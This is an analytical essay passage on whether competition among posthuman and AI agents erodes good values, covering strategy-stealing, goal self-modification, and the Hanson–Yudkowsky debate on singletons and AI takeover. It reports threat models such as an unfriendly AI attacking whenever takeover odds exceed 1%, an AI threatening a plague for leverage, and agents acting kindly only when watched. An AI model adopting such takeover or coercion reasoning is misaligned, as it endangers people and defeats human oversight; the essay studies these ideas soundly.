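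Endless work need not be miserable. Bostrom returned to this question in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage published online as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017). He warns readers not to assume that an upload would feel as they would if they had to work constantly and never saw their families again. *Superintelligence 18*, an online summary of part of the book, gives some reasons for optimism. Employers would probably copy people who liked working, and uploads would not suffer physical injuries. It is less clear whether happy workers would be more productive than indifferent ones, but if they were, selection could fill the world with them. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters might welcome this, but someone who also values friendship and art would still have lost a great deal.

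### A smaller share of a larger world

Bostrom would consider it a disastrous waste if conscious, pleasure-loving agents held a shrinking share of resources, even if nobody robbed them. But the same fall in share can reflect very different losses. Suppose these agents could have settled 1,000 star systems, but more efficient competitors reach 900 of them first. The agents end up with 10% of the settled systems and have lost 900. If the competitors instead settle 9,000 systems that nobody else could have reached, the agents still settle all 1,000 of theirs, so they again hold 10% but have lost nothing.

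Bostrom allows for this later in the paper. He wants to maximise the total resources of agents whose lives are worth living. He accepts that unconscious robots that own property could help with this if they made everyone richer. His objection to a shrinking share is therefore strongest in a race for a fixed stock of unclaimed resources.

Peaceful trade doesn't guarantee a good result either. After a talk by Carlsmith, a listener suggested that markets reward goodness because sellers have to give buyers what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve whoever can pay. Two unconscious agents, one making staples and the other paperclips, could both benefit from trading with each other forever.

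### Losses that an agreement can't prevent

In that July 2025 talk, Carlsmith separated the competitiveness of human labour from that of human values. When a parent hires a security guard, the guard's labour serves the parent's values. Similarly, AI systems could take every human job while working to achieve what people care about. Carlsmith finds it harder to say whether good values would make even the best workers less competitive.

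Bostrom distinguishes two ways competition can destroy value. One is negative-sum competition, such as an arms race, in which every participant would prefer an available alternative. Everyone therefore has a reason to want an agreement, though it may be hard to reach or enforce. He also describes a similar problem that can arise without rivalry. A million agents might all want conscious, playful beings to exist in the distant future, but each knows that its own contribution would make almost no difference. If they all use their resources for something else, such beings disappear, even though every agent would have preferred to give up a small amount to preserve them.

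In the other kind of competition, some agents win because of what they value, and they have no reason to want the outcome changed. Carlsmith describes these cases as failures of the strategy-stealing assumption. *The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), defines this as the claim that, for any strategy an AI with alien goals could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an equivalent strategy that gains about as much influence. The humans must be able to decide later how to use that influence.

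Suppose such an AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. If the humans split into 99 groups, each matching the AI in size and skill, no group should do worse than the AI, so together the humans would keep 99% of the influence. However, a minority can't always copy a majority's strategy. For example, working mainly with others who share your values helps more if those values are common.

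The assumption is most plausible when agents differ only in what they eventually do with their resources. Shulman's Eudaimonians rely on this when they expand first and create happy lives later.

Carlsmith's main counterexample is an agent with locust-like values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose an agent could reach the next galaxy 1% faster by burning its entire current galaxy. A paperclip-maker would refuse because it wants the matter for paperclips, and two paperclip-makers racing each other would agree not to burn their galaxies. The locust-like agent has no other use for a galaxy, so it gives up nothing by burning it and has no reason to join such an agreement.

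Carlsmith's conclusion that coordination doesn't solve this problem may be slightly too strong. A locust-like agent prefers more fuel to less, so its neighbours could give it some of theirs if it agreed to leave certain galaxies alone. But the neighbours could no longer put that fuel to better use, and an agent that expected to win the race would demand a lot of it.

### Other values that might be a handicap

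An agent that refuses to lie or cheat may lose to one that does both. Agents that oppose suffering and tyranny would have a similar disadvantage if the most productive way to run an economy involved either. Liberal democracies have done well over the past century, but Carlsmith points out that this is a short test that covers few of the possible political systems.

Agents that protect vulnerable beings also give their rivals more to threaten. Christiano's example is an AI that wants only paperclips and threatens to release a plague or destroy the ecosystems that humans depend on. People might put themselves into storage until the danger passed, though most would hate to. The AI might be vulnerable too, since it would depend on complex infrastructure.

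Carlsmith also mentions that agents could have an advantage if they don't mind their successors having different values, since they save the effort of preventing drift. Less cautious agents could similarly save time by never asking whether their strategy causes suffering, even if the answer would horrify them. Christiano is less worried about recklessness, at least as a cause of human extinction, because he thinks extinction is much easier to cause on purpose than by accident.

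Some of these handicaps reduce an agent's influence once but don't compound. Suppose humans own 99% of all resources but devote a tenth of them to the long-run future, while an AI with the other 1% devotes everything to it. The AI then has about 9% of the influence over that future. Christiano describes this as a one-time advantage that doesn't affect the rest of his argument. Wei Dai objects that even a one-time loss could cost humanity much of the universe's potential value.

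A small group may also have more to gain from threats than a large one. If agents with 1% of the resources credibly threaten to destroy the world unless they receive half, they may get another 49% of the total. The majority could gain at most the remaining 1% by making the same threat.

Christiano concluded that the strategy-stealing assumption isn't really true, but is close enough that we can act as if it were. In a poll on the essay's page, 23 readers estimated the probability that he was right. Their median estimate was 28%, and only four put it above 50%.

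Carlsmith admits that his method is slightly unfair, because he can compare good values with any imaginable competitor. Almost any agent would lose to some possible rival, but that matters only if such a rival comes to exist. A listener pointed out that nobody has fully locust-like values today, so the first locust-like agents would probably be only partly so. Carlsmith replied that competition would still push agents in that direction, because they may gain a small advantage each time they come to value power a little more for its own sake.

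Selection could also favour some good values. In a 2013 essay that Tomasik discusses, Christiano argued that evolution favours patience rather than selfishness. Patient investors eventually own more than impatient ones, and anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to gather resources, whether to help strangers or to make copies of themselves. Tomasik accepts that this could preserve some altruism, but expects altruists to remain a minority, since egoists who expect to live for billions of years can be just as patient. He thinks powerful agents will keep doing each other favours, but is less sure they will care about the powerless, who can't return favours.

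### Agents that trim their own goals

Even an agent that begins with good values might give up part of them to win allies. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) analyse how this could happen in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They argue that intelligent agents in some environments would change their goals, and that their intelligence would affect which new goals they chose. This would violate the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

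Suppose an AI wants Alice's help and promises to reward her afterwards. Once she has helped, it gains nothing by rewarding her, so she expects it to break its promise and refuses to help. The AI can solve this problem by editing its goals so that it strongly dislikes breaking promises. If Alice can see the edit, she agrees to help, and the AI does better even by its old goals. An agent usually has a reason to make such an edit only if it expects to gain by its current goals, cares how others will treat it, and has goals that others can at least partly observe. An agent much stronger than everyone else would have little reason to make one.

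Competition can make agents go further. An agent that gives 51% of its concern to its allies is a slightly better partner than one that gives them 50%. Miller and colleagues write *p* for the fraction of an agent's goals that it devotes to influencing others, which leaves 1 − *p* for everything else it wants. They argue that *p* will approach 1 in an environment that meets four conditions:

- Many agents compete for limited resources that they need to survive.
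- An agent that is slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies.
- All the agents have the same technology.
- They don't coordinate to reduce the competition.

To see why, suppose there are ten agents and the one with the lowest *p* will starve. If every agent has a *p* of 20%, one can make itself safe by moving to 21%. The others then have to follow, and they stop only when they have almost nothing left to give up. One of the three authors teaches this with a story about a famine in which Lord Voldemort offers to save the 70% of citizens who mutilate themselves most. Nearly everyone either accepts death or mutilates himself almost to the point of death, but the number saved is the same as if nobody had mutilated himself.

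This competition is negative-sum by Carlsmith's classification, because the agents would all be better off if they agreed to limit *p*. They could check one another's goals to help enforce the limit, but an agent might still cheat by making an edit that only one neighbour could see.

Agents can also lose their original goals through a series of voluntary changes. In one example, a paperclip-maker allies with a thumbtack-maker, and each edits its goals to care equally about both products. A powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because by their new standards the extra thumbtacks make up for the lost paperclips. The former paperclip-maker now works to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have avoided this by committing from the start to refuse any later change that would be a loss by its original goals. If agents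 generally take this precaution, the weight they give to their original goals may become very small but will probably not reach zero.

The condition that a slightly less competitive agent dies is hard to meet. An agent that owns a star and can defend it won't starve just because others trust it a little less. It might miss some profitable deals, but it could keep its goals. An upload that lives on rented computers and earns barely enough to pay for them is in much greater danger. Secure property could therefore protect the values of those who own a lot, but do little for anyone who must keep finding work to survive.

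Some of the values that replace the original ones could be good. An agent might become sincerely honest and loyal to its partners. It might also make itself vengeful, or unwilling to accept less than $80 when it and another agent have to agree on how to divide $100.

### What nature suggests

Millidge doubts that harsh competition removes all values or makes every competitor alike. His example is plankton, which compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same throughout. Many kinds coexist there, although Hardin's competitive exclusion principle seems to predict that a single best kind would replace the rest. Millidge gives several reasons for this variety. An organism has limited energy, so it can't be the best at everything, and each new species creates opportunities for others to live on it or alongside it. When a species becomes very common, others also benefit more from specialising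 in countering it.

Biologists call this last effect negative frequency-dependent selection, which means a type does worse as it becomes more common. For example, predators may learn to look for the most common kind of prey and overlook the others. The rare kinds then survive better and multiply until they are common enough for predators to notice.

Miller and colleagues mention a similar case, in which some agents are aggressive and others passive. Suppose agents meet in random pairs and compete for a prize worth 10. Two passive agents split it equally, and an aggressive agent takes it all from a passive one. Two aggressive agents each have an even chance of winning, but each spends 10 on the dispute, so each loses 5 on average. The dispute could be a lawsuit or a price war, so it need not be violent.

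| Share of agents that are aggressive | Average gain of an aggressive agent | Average gain of a passive agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 30% | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 70% | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | −3.5 | 0.5 |

Aggressive agents do better while they are a minority, and passive agents do better once aggressive ones are a majority. If the more successful type always spreads, the population settles at half of each. Competition can therefore preserve variety and still leave everyone worse off, since the average agent gains only 2.5, whereas everyone would gain 5 if all were passive.

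Frequency dependence can also reduce variety. Bostrom's standard modules become more useful as more agents adopt the same standard, so a common type can become even more common. Artificial minds may be able to copy a rival's best features, or the whole rival, much faster than plankton can. If so, a rare type might not keep its advantage for long.

Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, also expect a great variety of posthuman minds, but for nearly the opposite reason. They think abundance will free agents from competing for limited resources, so the agents can take survival for granted. They could then develop in different ways, but only if they didn't multiply until resources were scarce again.

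Millidge thinks competition can produce kindness as well as variety, because he traces human kindness to the advantages of cooperating. He thinks a lack of competitive pressure mostly leads to random drift. He also points out that many other mammals seem to feel affection and enjoy play, so these values may not be unique to humans.

Commenters on his talk gave reasons to doubt this. One argued that evolution could have made humans cooperate through very different drives. Another said that corporations can make agreements and build reputations, but that a world containing only corporations would be dead. That world is very close to Bostrom's world of networks. Millidge replied that competition can produce goodness but doesn't always do so, and that cooperation among AIs need not include humans or resemble what we call good. With that conceded, he and Bostrom disagree mainly about how likely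 a good outcome is.

### What a locust-like world might keep

Carlsmith thinks the word "locust" may make such a world sound worse than it would be. Locust-like agents would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so he expects them to keep learning and becoming more intelligent. If any mind that can reason about itself and its surroundings is conscious, their world would contain a lot of consciousness. It might also contain changing ecosystems of competing strategies instead of copies of one design.

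He is less hopeful about other values. Agents might feel pleasure when they got what they wanted, but he finds this harder to argue for. Some people think whatever works well is beautiful, but he doesn't find missiles beautiful and thinks factories are only "okay". Cooperation might survive among equals without making anyone kind to the weak. He compares the prospect to nature today, which some people admire and others find appalling, and concludes that a world of unrestrained competition could plausibly be so bad that we shouldn't simply let it happen.

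Intelligence might not survive everywhere. One of Carlsmith's listeners suggested that a superintelligent agent could start a mindless blight in each galaxy it reached, if that was the fastest way to consume the galaxy. Carlsmith thought competition would eventually favour intelligent agents, but he accepted that a simpler type might do well for a time. He also doubted that agents can be ranked on a single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land.

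*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, predicts that the winners will value intelligence for its own sake. It argues that a paperclip-maker has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, and that this extra work would be a disadvantage in a close race. A commenter countered that ants are very successful without being intelligent, and that huge numbers of simple agents that copied themselves quickly and borrowed each other's best features might outcompete a few brilliant ones.

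### Evidence that would help

Some of these disagreements can be tested. Bostrom's outsourcing scenario becomes more likely if loosely connected specialist systems keep outperforming integrated minds on the same hardware, and less likely if the best systems still need their parts to develop together. Neither result would settle whether anyone was conscious, because that would require a theory of consciousness good enough to apply to minds very unlike human ones.

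Researchers could also measure how much an agent loses by having scruples. They could let agents that differ only in their values compete for a long time. If the more scrupulous agents lost a little at the start and then kept pace, that would support Christiano's view that strategy-stealing is a good approximation. If they kept falling further behind, that would support Carlsmith's concern, unless the handicap shrank once most of the remaining agents were unscrupulous.

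That last possibility is also a test of Millidge's argument. Researchers could add a few agents of a rare type to a population and see whether they did better than the common type. The agents would have to be able to copy, merge and redesign themselves, because these abilities could make a posthuman economy unlike an ocean of plankton. To test whether kindness lasts, they could include some agents that had nothing to offer and could never retaliate. If the others looked after these agents only while someone important was watching, competition would have made them good partners without making them compassionate.

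*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* lists observations that would count against its argument, such as AI models keeping the exact goals of their training as they become much more capable, or agents with narrow goals regularly beating intelligence-seekers in complex environments. Either would make it more likely that the goals of posthuman agents depend on how they begin. If goals instead drift towards whatever helps an agent grow, giving the first agents good values would offer much less protection.

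## Whether competition could be restrained, and by what force

Agents with good values would be safer if something restrained the agents that grow faster without such values. Bostrom argued in his 2004 paper that only a singleton could do this. A country or colony can control how its own population evolves, but if that control slows its growth, it falls behind rivals that set no limits.

Suppose half of a country's resources belong to agents whose holdings grow at 5% a year, and half to agents whose holdings grow at 4%. Each year, the government takes 0.5% of the faster group's holdings and gives it to the slower group, so both grow at 4.5%. A neighbouring country starts with the same resources and the same mixture of agents but has no such tax. Its fast growers gradually take over, and its average growth rate rises towards 5%. The taxed country's share of the two countries' combined resources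 falls from half to 17% after 460 years and about 1% after 1,000. The tax keeps the two groups equal at home, but the neighbour's fast growers still end up with nearly everything. A singleton could impose the same tax without being outgrown because it would have no untaxed neighbours.

Bostrom proposes restraining competition with taxes, subsidies and bans. Taxes and subsidies change the growth rates in the replicator equation. A singleton could tax uploads that copy themselves freely, or pay agents to spend time on friendship and art. It would have to keep adjusting the taxes and subsidies as agents found new ways to grow, and some agents would fake friendships to collect the subsidy. A ban removes a type of agent altogether, but enforcement has to be very thorough. If one banned upload escaped and its population doubled every ten days, there could be 69 billion copies within a year, given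 enough hardware.

### The forms a singleton could take

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, requires only that a singleton be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major matters such as taxation and the division of territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or an upload that had enhanced itself and taken over. A machine might enforce a few background rules so discreetly that the inhabitants hardly noticed it. But a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

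Some of the singletons on Bostrom's list have no ruler. He would count all advanced agents together as a singleton if they came to share the same fundamental values. He would also count a universal moral code that required its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents followed such a code, outsiders would gain by joining, and the followers could enforce it themselves.

Bostrom's broad definition of a singleton makes his claim easier to defend but less informative. If any arrangement that coordinates the whole world counts as a singleton, it is almost true by definition that only a singleton can solve a worldwide coordination problem, and this doesn't imply that the world needs a ruler.

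### Assadi's lower bound

Assadi separates some of the possibilities that Bostrom combines. Any one of his three conditions (a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or a strong defensive advantage) could prevent an evolutionary future. If such a future is inevitable when all three are absent, its probability can't be lower than the probability that all three are absent:

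P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi doesn't offer estimates of his own. The figures below are only illustrations.

| No world government | No strong coordination, given no world government | No strong defensive advantage, given neither | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
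| 60% | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 80% | 10% | 7% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |

Putting the bound below 1% requires high confidence, such as being 80% sure of each condition in turn or 99% sure of any one of them. The word "given" matters because the conditions may be correlated. If the world's powers fail to form a government because they distrust each other, they will probably find other kinds of coordination hard too.

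An evolutionary future might not be inevitable even when all three conditions are absent. Competitors might have too few doublings left for small differences to matter, or they might all grow equally fast and preserve their goals perfectly. Either could keep even unrestrained competition from changing the world much. If an evolutionary future were only 80% likely without the three conditions, the 15% in the first row would fall to 12%. Assadi makes a similar adjustment for the chance that humanity first goes extinct or loses control to AI. A 20% chance of that would also reduce 15% to 12%.

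The true probability could also be well above the bound, since a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. The calculation doesn't estimate the probability of violence, because an evolutionary future could be peaceful.

### How a world government might arise

Existing international bodies have little power to coerce countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries obtain civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds trying to build weapons. Assadi thinks such bodies would become a world government if they gained the power to enforce their decisions directly. He also mentions Hanson's suggestion that national elites are merging into a single global elite, which could slowly become a world government.

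A world government could also come from a movement that nobody has foreseen. Assadi writes that someone in 600 who wondered whether one state would come to control the Middle East and North Africa would have compared the Persians with the Byzantines and missed the rise of Islam. He offers this as an example of how government might spread mostly by consent, but it is at least as good an example of conquest, since Arab armies took much of that territory by force.

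Unequal growth could make conquest possible. By Assadi's figures, the industrial revolution raised Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%, and he suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to 95%. But Britain's economy grew about 17 times as much as the rest of the world's, and the same advantage would take a country from 15% to only about 76%. Reaching 95% would require it to grow more than 100 times as much. A Singularity might allow this, unless several countries went through one at nearly the same time.

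Growth of the fittest might therefore produce a singleton that ends it. But by then competition would have determined who ruled, and the winner would have whatever values had helped it win. An early agreement could protect values that would lose such a contest, but it would have to last. Assadi points out that even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth will support life.

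### Hanson and Yudkowsky on total war

In November 2008, Shulman suggested that a state with a lead in uploads or AI could use it to disarm dictatorships and solve collective problems by creating a singleton. Hanson thought such talk was dangerous. In *Total Tech Wars* and the posts that followed, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2008) argued over whether a powerful new technology would lead to this kind of struggle only if people expected it to, or whatever they expected.

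Hanson defined total war by what the participants believe. A group convinced that its enemy will accept only complete victory stops cooperating, suppresses dissent and puts everything into winning. Once any substantial group believes this, others may have to act as if it were true. Fighting need not start immediately, since the best strategy may be to grow quietly and convert the gains into weapons at the end. Hanson pointed out that every major technology creates winners and losers, but that most winners live within systems of peace and property and seldom do others much harm. He wanted anyone who thought AI was different to explain why.

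Yudkowsky disliked the term "total war" and called the scenario "winner take all", meaning that a technology gives someone the option of becoming a singleton, whether or not they take it. He described three kinds of technological progress. If progress is smooth, nobody gets the option. If it is steeper, a leader can pull ahead through compound growth, but only if competitors don't share what they learn. If it has sudden cliffs, someone will get the option even if everyone has shared everything up to that point. Expectations can be self-fulfilling only in the second case. He thought advanced nanotechnology probably belonged there, but that AI had cliffs.

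His example was an unfriendly AI that values trading with the world at 10 and taking it over at 1,000. If a failed attempt is worth nothing to the AI, it does better by attacking whenever its chance of success is above 1%, so deterrence would have to be almost perfect. The example leaves out any earlier agreement that the AI can't break, and Yudkowsky accepted that such an agreement could change its choice.

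Yudkowsky found a future without a singleton abhorrent. Agents that could all attack each other would waste huge amounts of energy on defence, and others would burn the cosmic commons. He also imagined a serial killer's descendant torturing a vast number of captive minds in a star system it could defend against rescuers. Only a rule that applied everywhere could prevent that. If no AI could improve itself fast enough to take over, he would want uploads to set up a constitutional operating system in which a majority vote decided who could change the basic rules.

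Hanson agreed that some kinds of singleton might be desirable, but he worried that creating one might require a war. He told Yudkowsky that announcing a plan for an AI to take over the world sounded like declaring war on everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that a total war has to involve violence at some point, whereas he was writing a computer program and cooperated with the rest of the world whenever he shopped at a supermarket.

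The disagreement was partly about words. Hanson said that, if everything is at stake, "it doesn't really matter if they shoot you or just starve you to death". The method may not matter to the victim, but it matters to anyone trying to prevent the death, because secure ownership of a power supply protects against being outbid but does little against a missile. Hanson's other point, which doesn't depend on the definition of war, was that an AI project might provoke serious violence for nothing if it threatened to take over and turned out to be unable to.

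Yudkowsky and Hanson's main factual disagreement was about how fast AI would improve. Yudkowsky thought an AI might go from far below human intelligence to far above it in less than a week, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hanson found this the hardest part to believe, but said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if he accepted Yudkowsky's assumptions. Slower progress would give rivals time to share discoveries or negotiate, which would weaken the case for seizing control early.

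### Sharing without a ruler

Garrett Hardin, who proposed the two-depositor bank, also wrote the best-known account of how people ruin shared resources, "The Tragedy of the Commons". He assumed that the only remedies were state management and state-enforced private property. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found communities that had sustained shared resources without either.

One example Assadi takes from her work is the fishing community of Alanya, in Turkey. In the 1970s, its fishers limited the number of licences and divided the fishing area into numbered spots, far enough apart that boats didn't interfere with one another. They drew lots for starting places, then each moved one spot along every day. Everyone got a turn at the good spots, and a fisher whose turn it was had a reason to watch for intruders. The fishers monitored and enforced the rules themselves. Swiss and Japanese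 farmers have protected common land in similar ways for centuries, and Spanish and Philippine farmers have shared scarce water.

These arrangements worked among neighbours of roughly equal strength who expected to keep dealing with each other. A posthuman agent might be a million times stronger than its neighbour. It might also copy itself and demand a second licence, which no fisher in Alanya could do. The fishers enforced their own rules, but Turkey also had police and courts to deter anyone who considered killing a rival for a better spot.

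Assadi also mentions that an international campaign succeeded in limiting CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, without a world government to enforce it. But giving up one group of chemicals is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up growth, and a country that cheated would not have grown fast enough to conquer the rest.

Commenters on *Singletons Rule OK*, one of Yudkowsky's posts in the debate, discussed whether independent powers could enforce rules across space. One commenter, Russell, thought a hundred concerned neighbours could stop the torturer Yudkowsky described by threatening him with star-powered lasers, without needing a singleton. Another objected that if punishing offenders takes resources, agents that care only about reproducing won't do it. Russell replied that the punishers could keep some of what they seized. This would give them a reason to punish offenders,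 but it would also give them an incentive to invent offences.

They would also need to know what was happening inside the torturer's system. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody can detect tortured minds from the light a planet reflects. Russell suggested that a healthy society could publish a rough, checkable account of how it used its resources. Any agent that refused would attract suspicion, though it might only be protecting secrets it needed for defence.

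Property rights could restrain some rivals without anyone having to plan the whole future. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Assadi argues that AIs given property rights would come to rely on the property system, and so would not kill or rob humans, because doing so would undermine something extremely valuable to them. An AI might also fear being the next victim. This restraint works best when no AI is strong enough to protect its possessions alone and when AIs can't agree to exclude humans while still respecting one another's property. Property rights would still leave the fastest-growing agents free to outgrow everyone else.

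Hanson's *Chalmers Reply #2*, part of an exchange with the philosopher David Chalmers, proposes preserving values through contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to keep particular loyalties. Hanson thinks this would be easier and safer than the strict controls needed to stop disliked values from ever arising, and he notes that such contracts have many successful precedents. But a younger generation that grows much stronger than the older one may also be stronger than the court that must enforce the contracts.

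### What restraint could cost

Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a lot of restraint, at least on agents with locust-like values, but he finds the prospect frightening. A government might have to forbid anyone to create such agents, and limit space colonisation, reproduction, technological progress and military power. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Such a government might destroy agents that had not yet harmed anyone.

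The government would also have to know what to look for. Competition acts on individuals, organisations and ideas at once, and an agent may come to love power only gradually, after years of using it for good purposes. Carlsmith is unsure whether anyone could control all this, even with the most advanced technology possible. Freezing everything would prevent harmful changes but also keep people from learning that their original values were mistaken.

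People who want more central control often imagine the version they would choose. Carlsmith warns that they may get something else, such as a totalitarian state or an incompetent one that protects itself from better ideas, as guilds and monopolies do. He also fears that the world might end up with a single, stagnant culture.

Competition between states now corrects some of these failures. According to Bostrom, rivals overtake a badly run state, its people leave, foreign inventions reach it, and successful neighbours give reformers a model to follow. Other states may also invade. A singleton would have no neighbours to correct it. It could allow many different societies inside it, which would preserve models for reformers and perhaps the freedom to leave, but none of those societies could overthrow it.

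Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a world dictatorship could find stagnation useful. A ruler without competitors can simply forbid change, which is much easier than working out which changes are safe to allow, as a ruler with competitors must.

Hanson (2021), in *Will World Government Rot?*, adds that many systems decay with age, and that global governance may increase the risk of the whole world decaying at once. Decay might at least let people escape a bad government. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he concludes that the worst case is a world government that is good at achieving bad aims.

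Restraint could leave a civilisation unprepared for outsiders too. When a listener asked about this, Carlsmith accepted that a restrained civilisation would probably lose to fully grown power-seeking aliens, or waste resources in an arms race with them. He guesses that life is so rare that there are no aliens within reach.

### Whether restraint would reduce violence

A singleton could stop its subjects from waging war on each other, but only by being stronger than any of them. Assadi starts from Max Weber's definition of a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate violence within a territory. A world state would extend that monopoly everywhere. If it worked well, it might rarely use force, because nobody would expect to defeat it.

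The danger of a singleton is that everyone would depend on one ruler. Suppose that any government, whether a singleton or one of a thousand equal powers, has a 1% chance per century of becoming murderous. If rebels or neighbours remove each murderous government among the thousand after about a century, roughly 1% of the population lives under one at any time. A singleton that starts out harmless has a 63% chance of becoming murderous within 10,000 years, and nobody can then remove it. To keep that chance below 1%, its risk per century would have to be about a hundredth of each smaller government's.

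The smaller governments would also fight each other, so the singleton might still save lives if those wars were frequent or terrible enough. Assadi points out that artificial minds need not age or die, and that people might be able to reset them to an earlier state if their goals drifted. This technology might make the singleton more reliable, but it could preserve a bad ruler just as well.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post preferred competing powers to a singleton, even with many incidental casualties, because some people would then be free some of the time. The commenter quoted Lord Acton's warning that power tends to corrupt, and expected a tyrant to seize control of any singleton eventually. Yudkowsky answered that Acton was describing humans, and that a well-designed AI would have no such tendency. This answer doesn't address the possibility of corrupt designers, and Yudkowsky accepted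 that trusting the designers was not a simple problem.

Another commenter argued that uncertainty about morality favours a singleton, because a singleton that proves to be a mistake can dissolve itself, whereas nobody can recall a wave of colonists. But the singleton would have to want to do so. Bostrom thinks surveillance and mind control might make a singleton permanently stable, and one that used them for that purpose would be unlikely to give up power.

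The transition to a singleton could be more violent than what came before or after it. Bostrom warns that creating one by force would be risky while its opponents were still powerful, and that trying to prevent it could be risky too. Agents that expect to lose their independence permanently have the same reason to attack early as any declining power. Transferring authority gradually would give them less reason to attack as long as they could still resist if the new government broke its promises, but eventually they would lose that ability and have to trust it.

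The amount of force also depends on what the singleton tries to control. If it only forbids attacks, it needs force only against attackers, but slower-growing agents can still lose nearly all of their share. If it also tries to prevent that loss, it must be ready to use force against agents that have attacked no one but grow too fast or want the wrong things.
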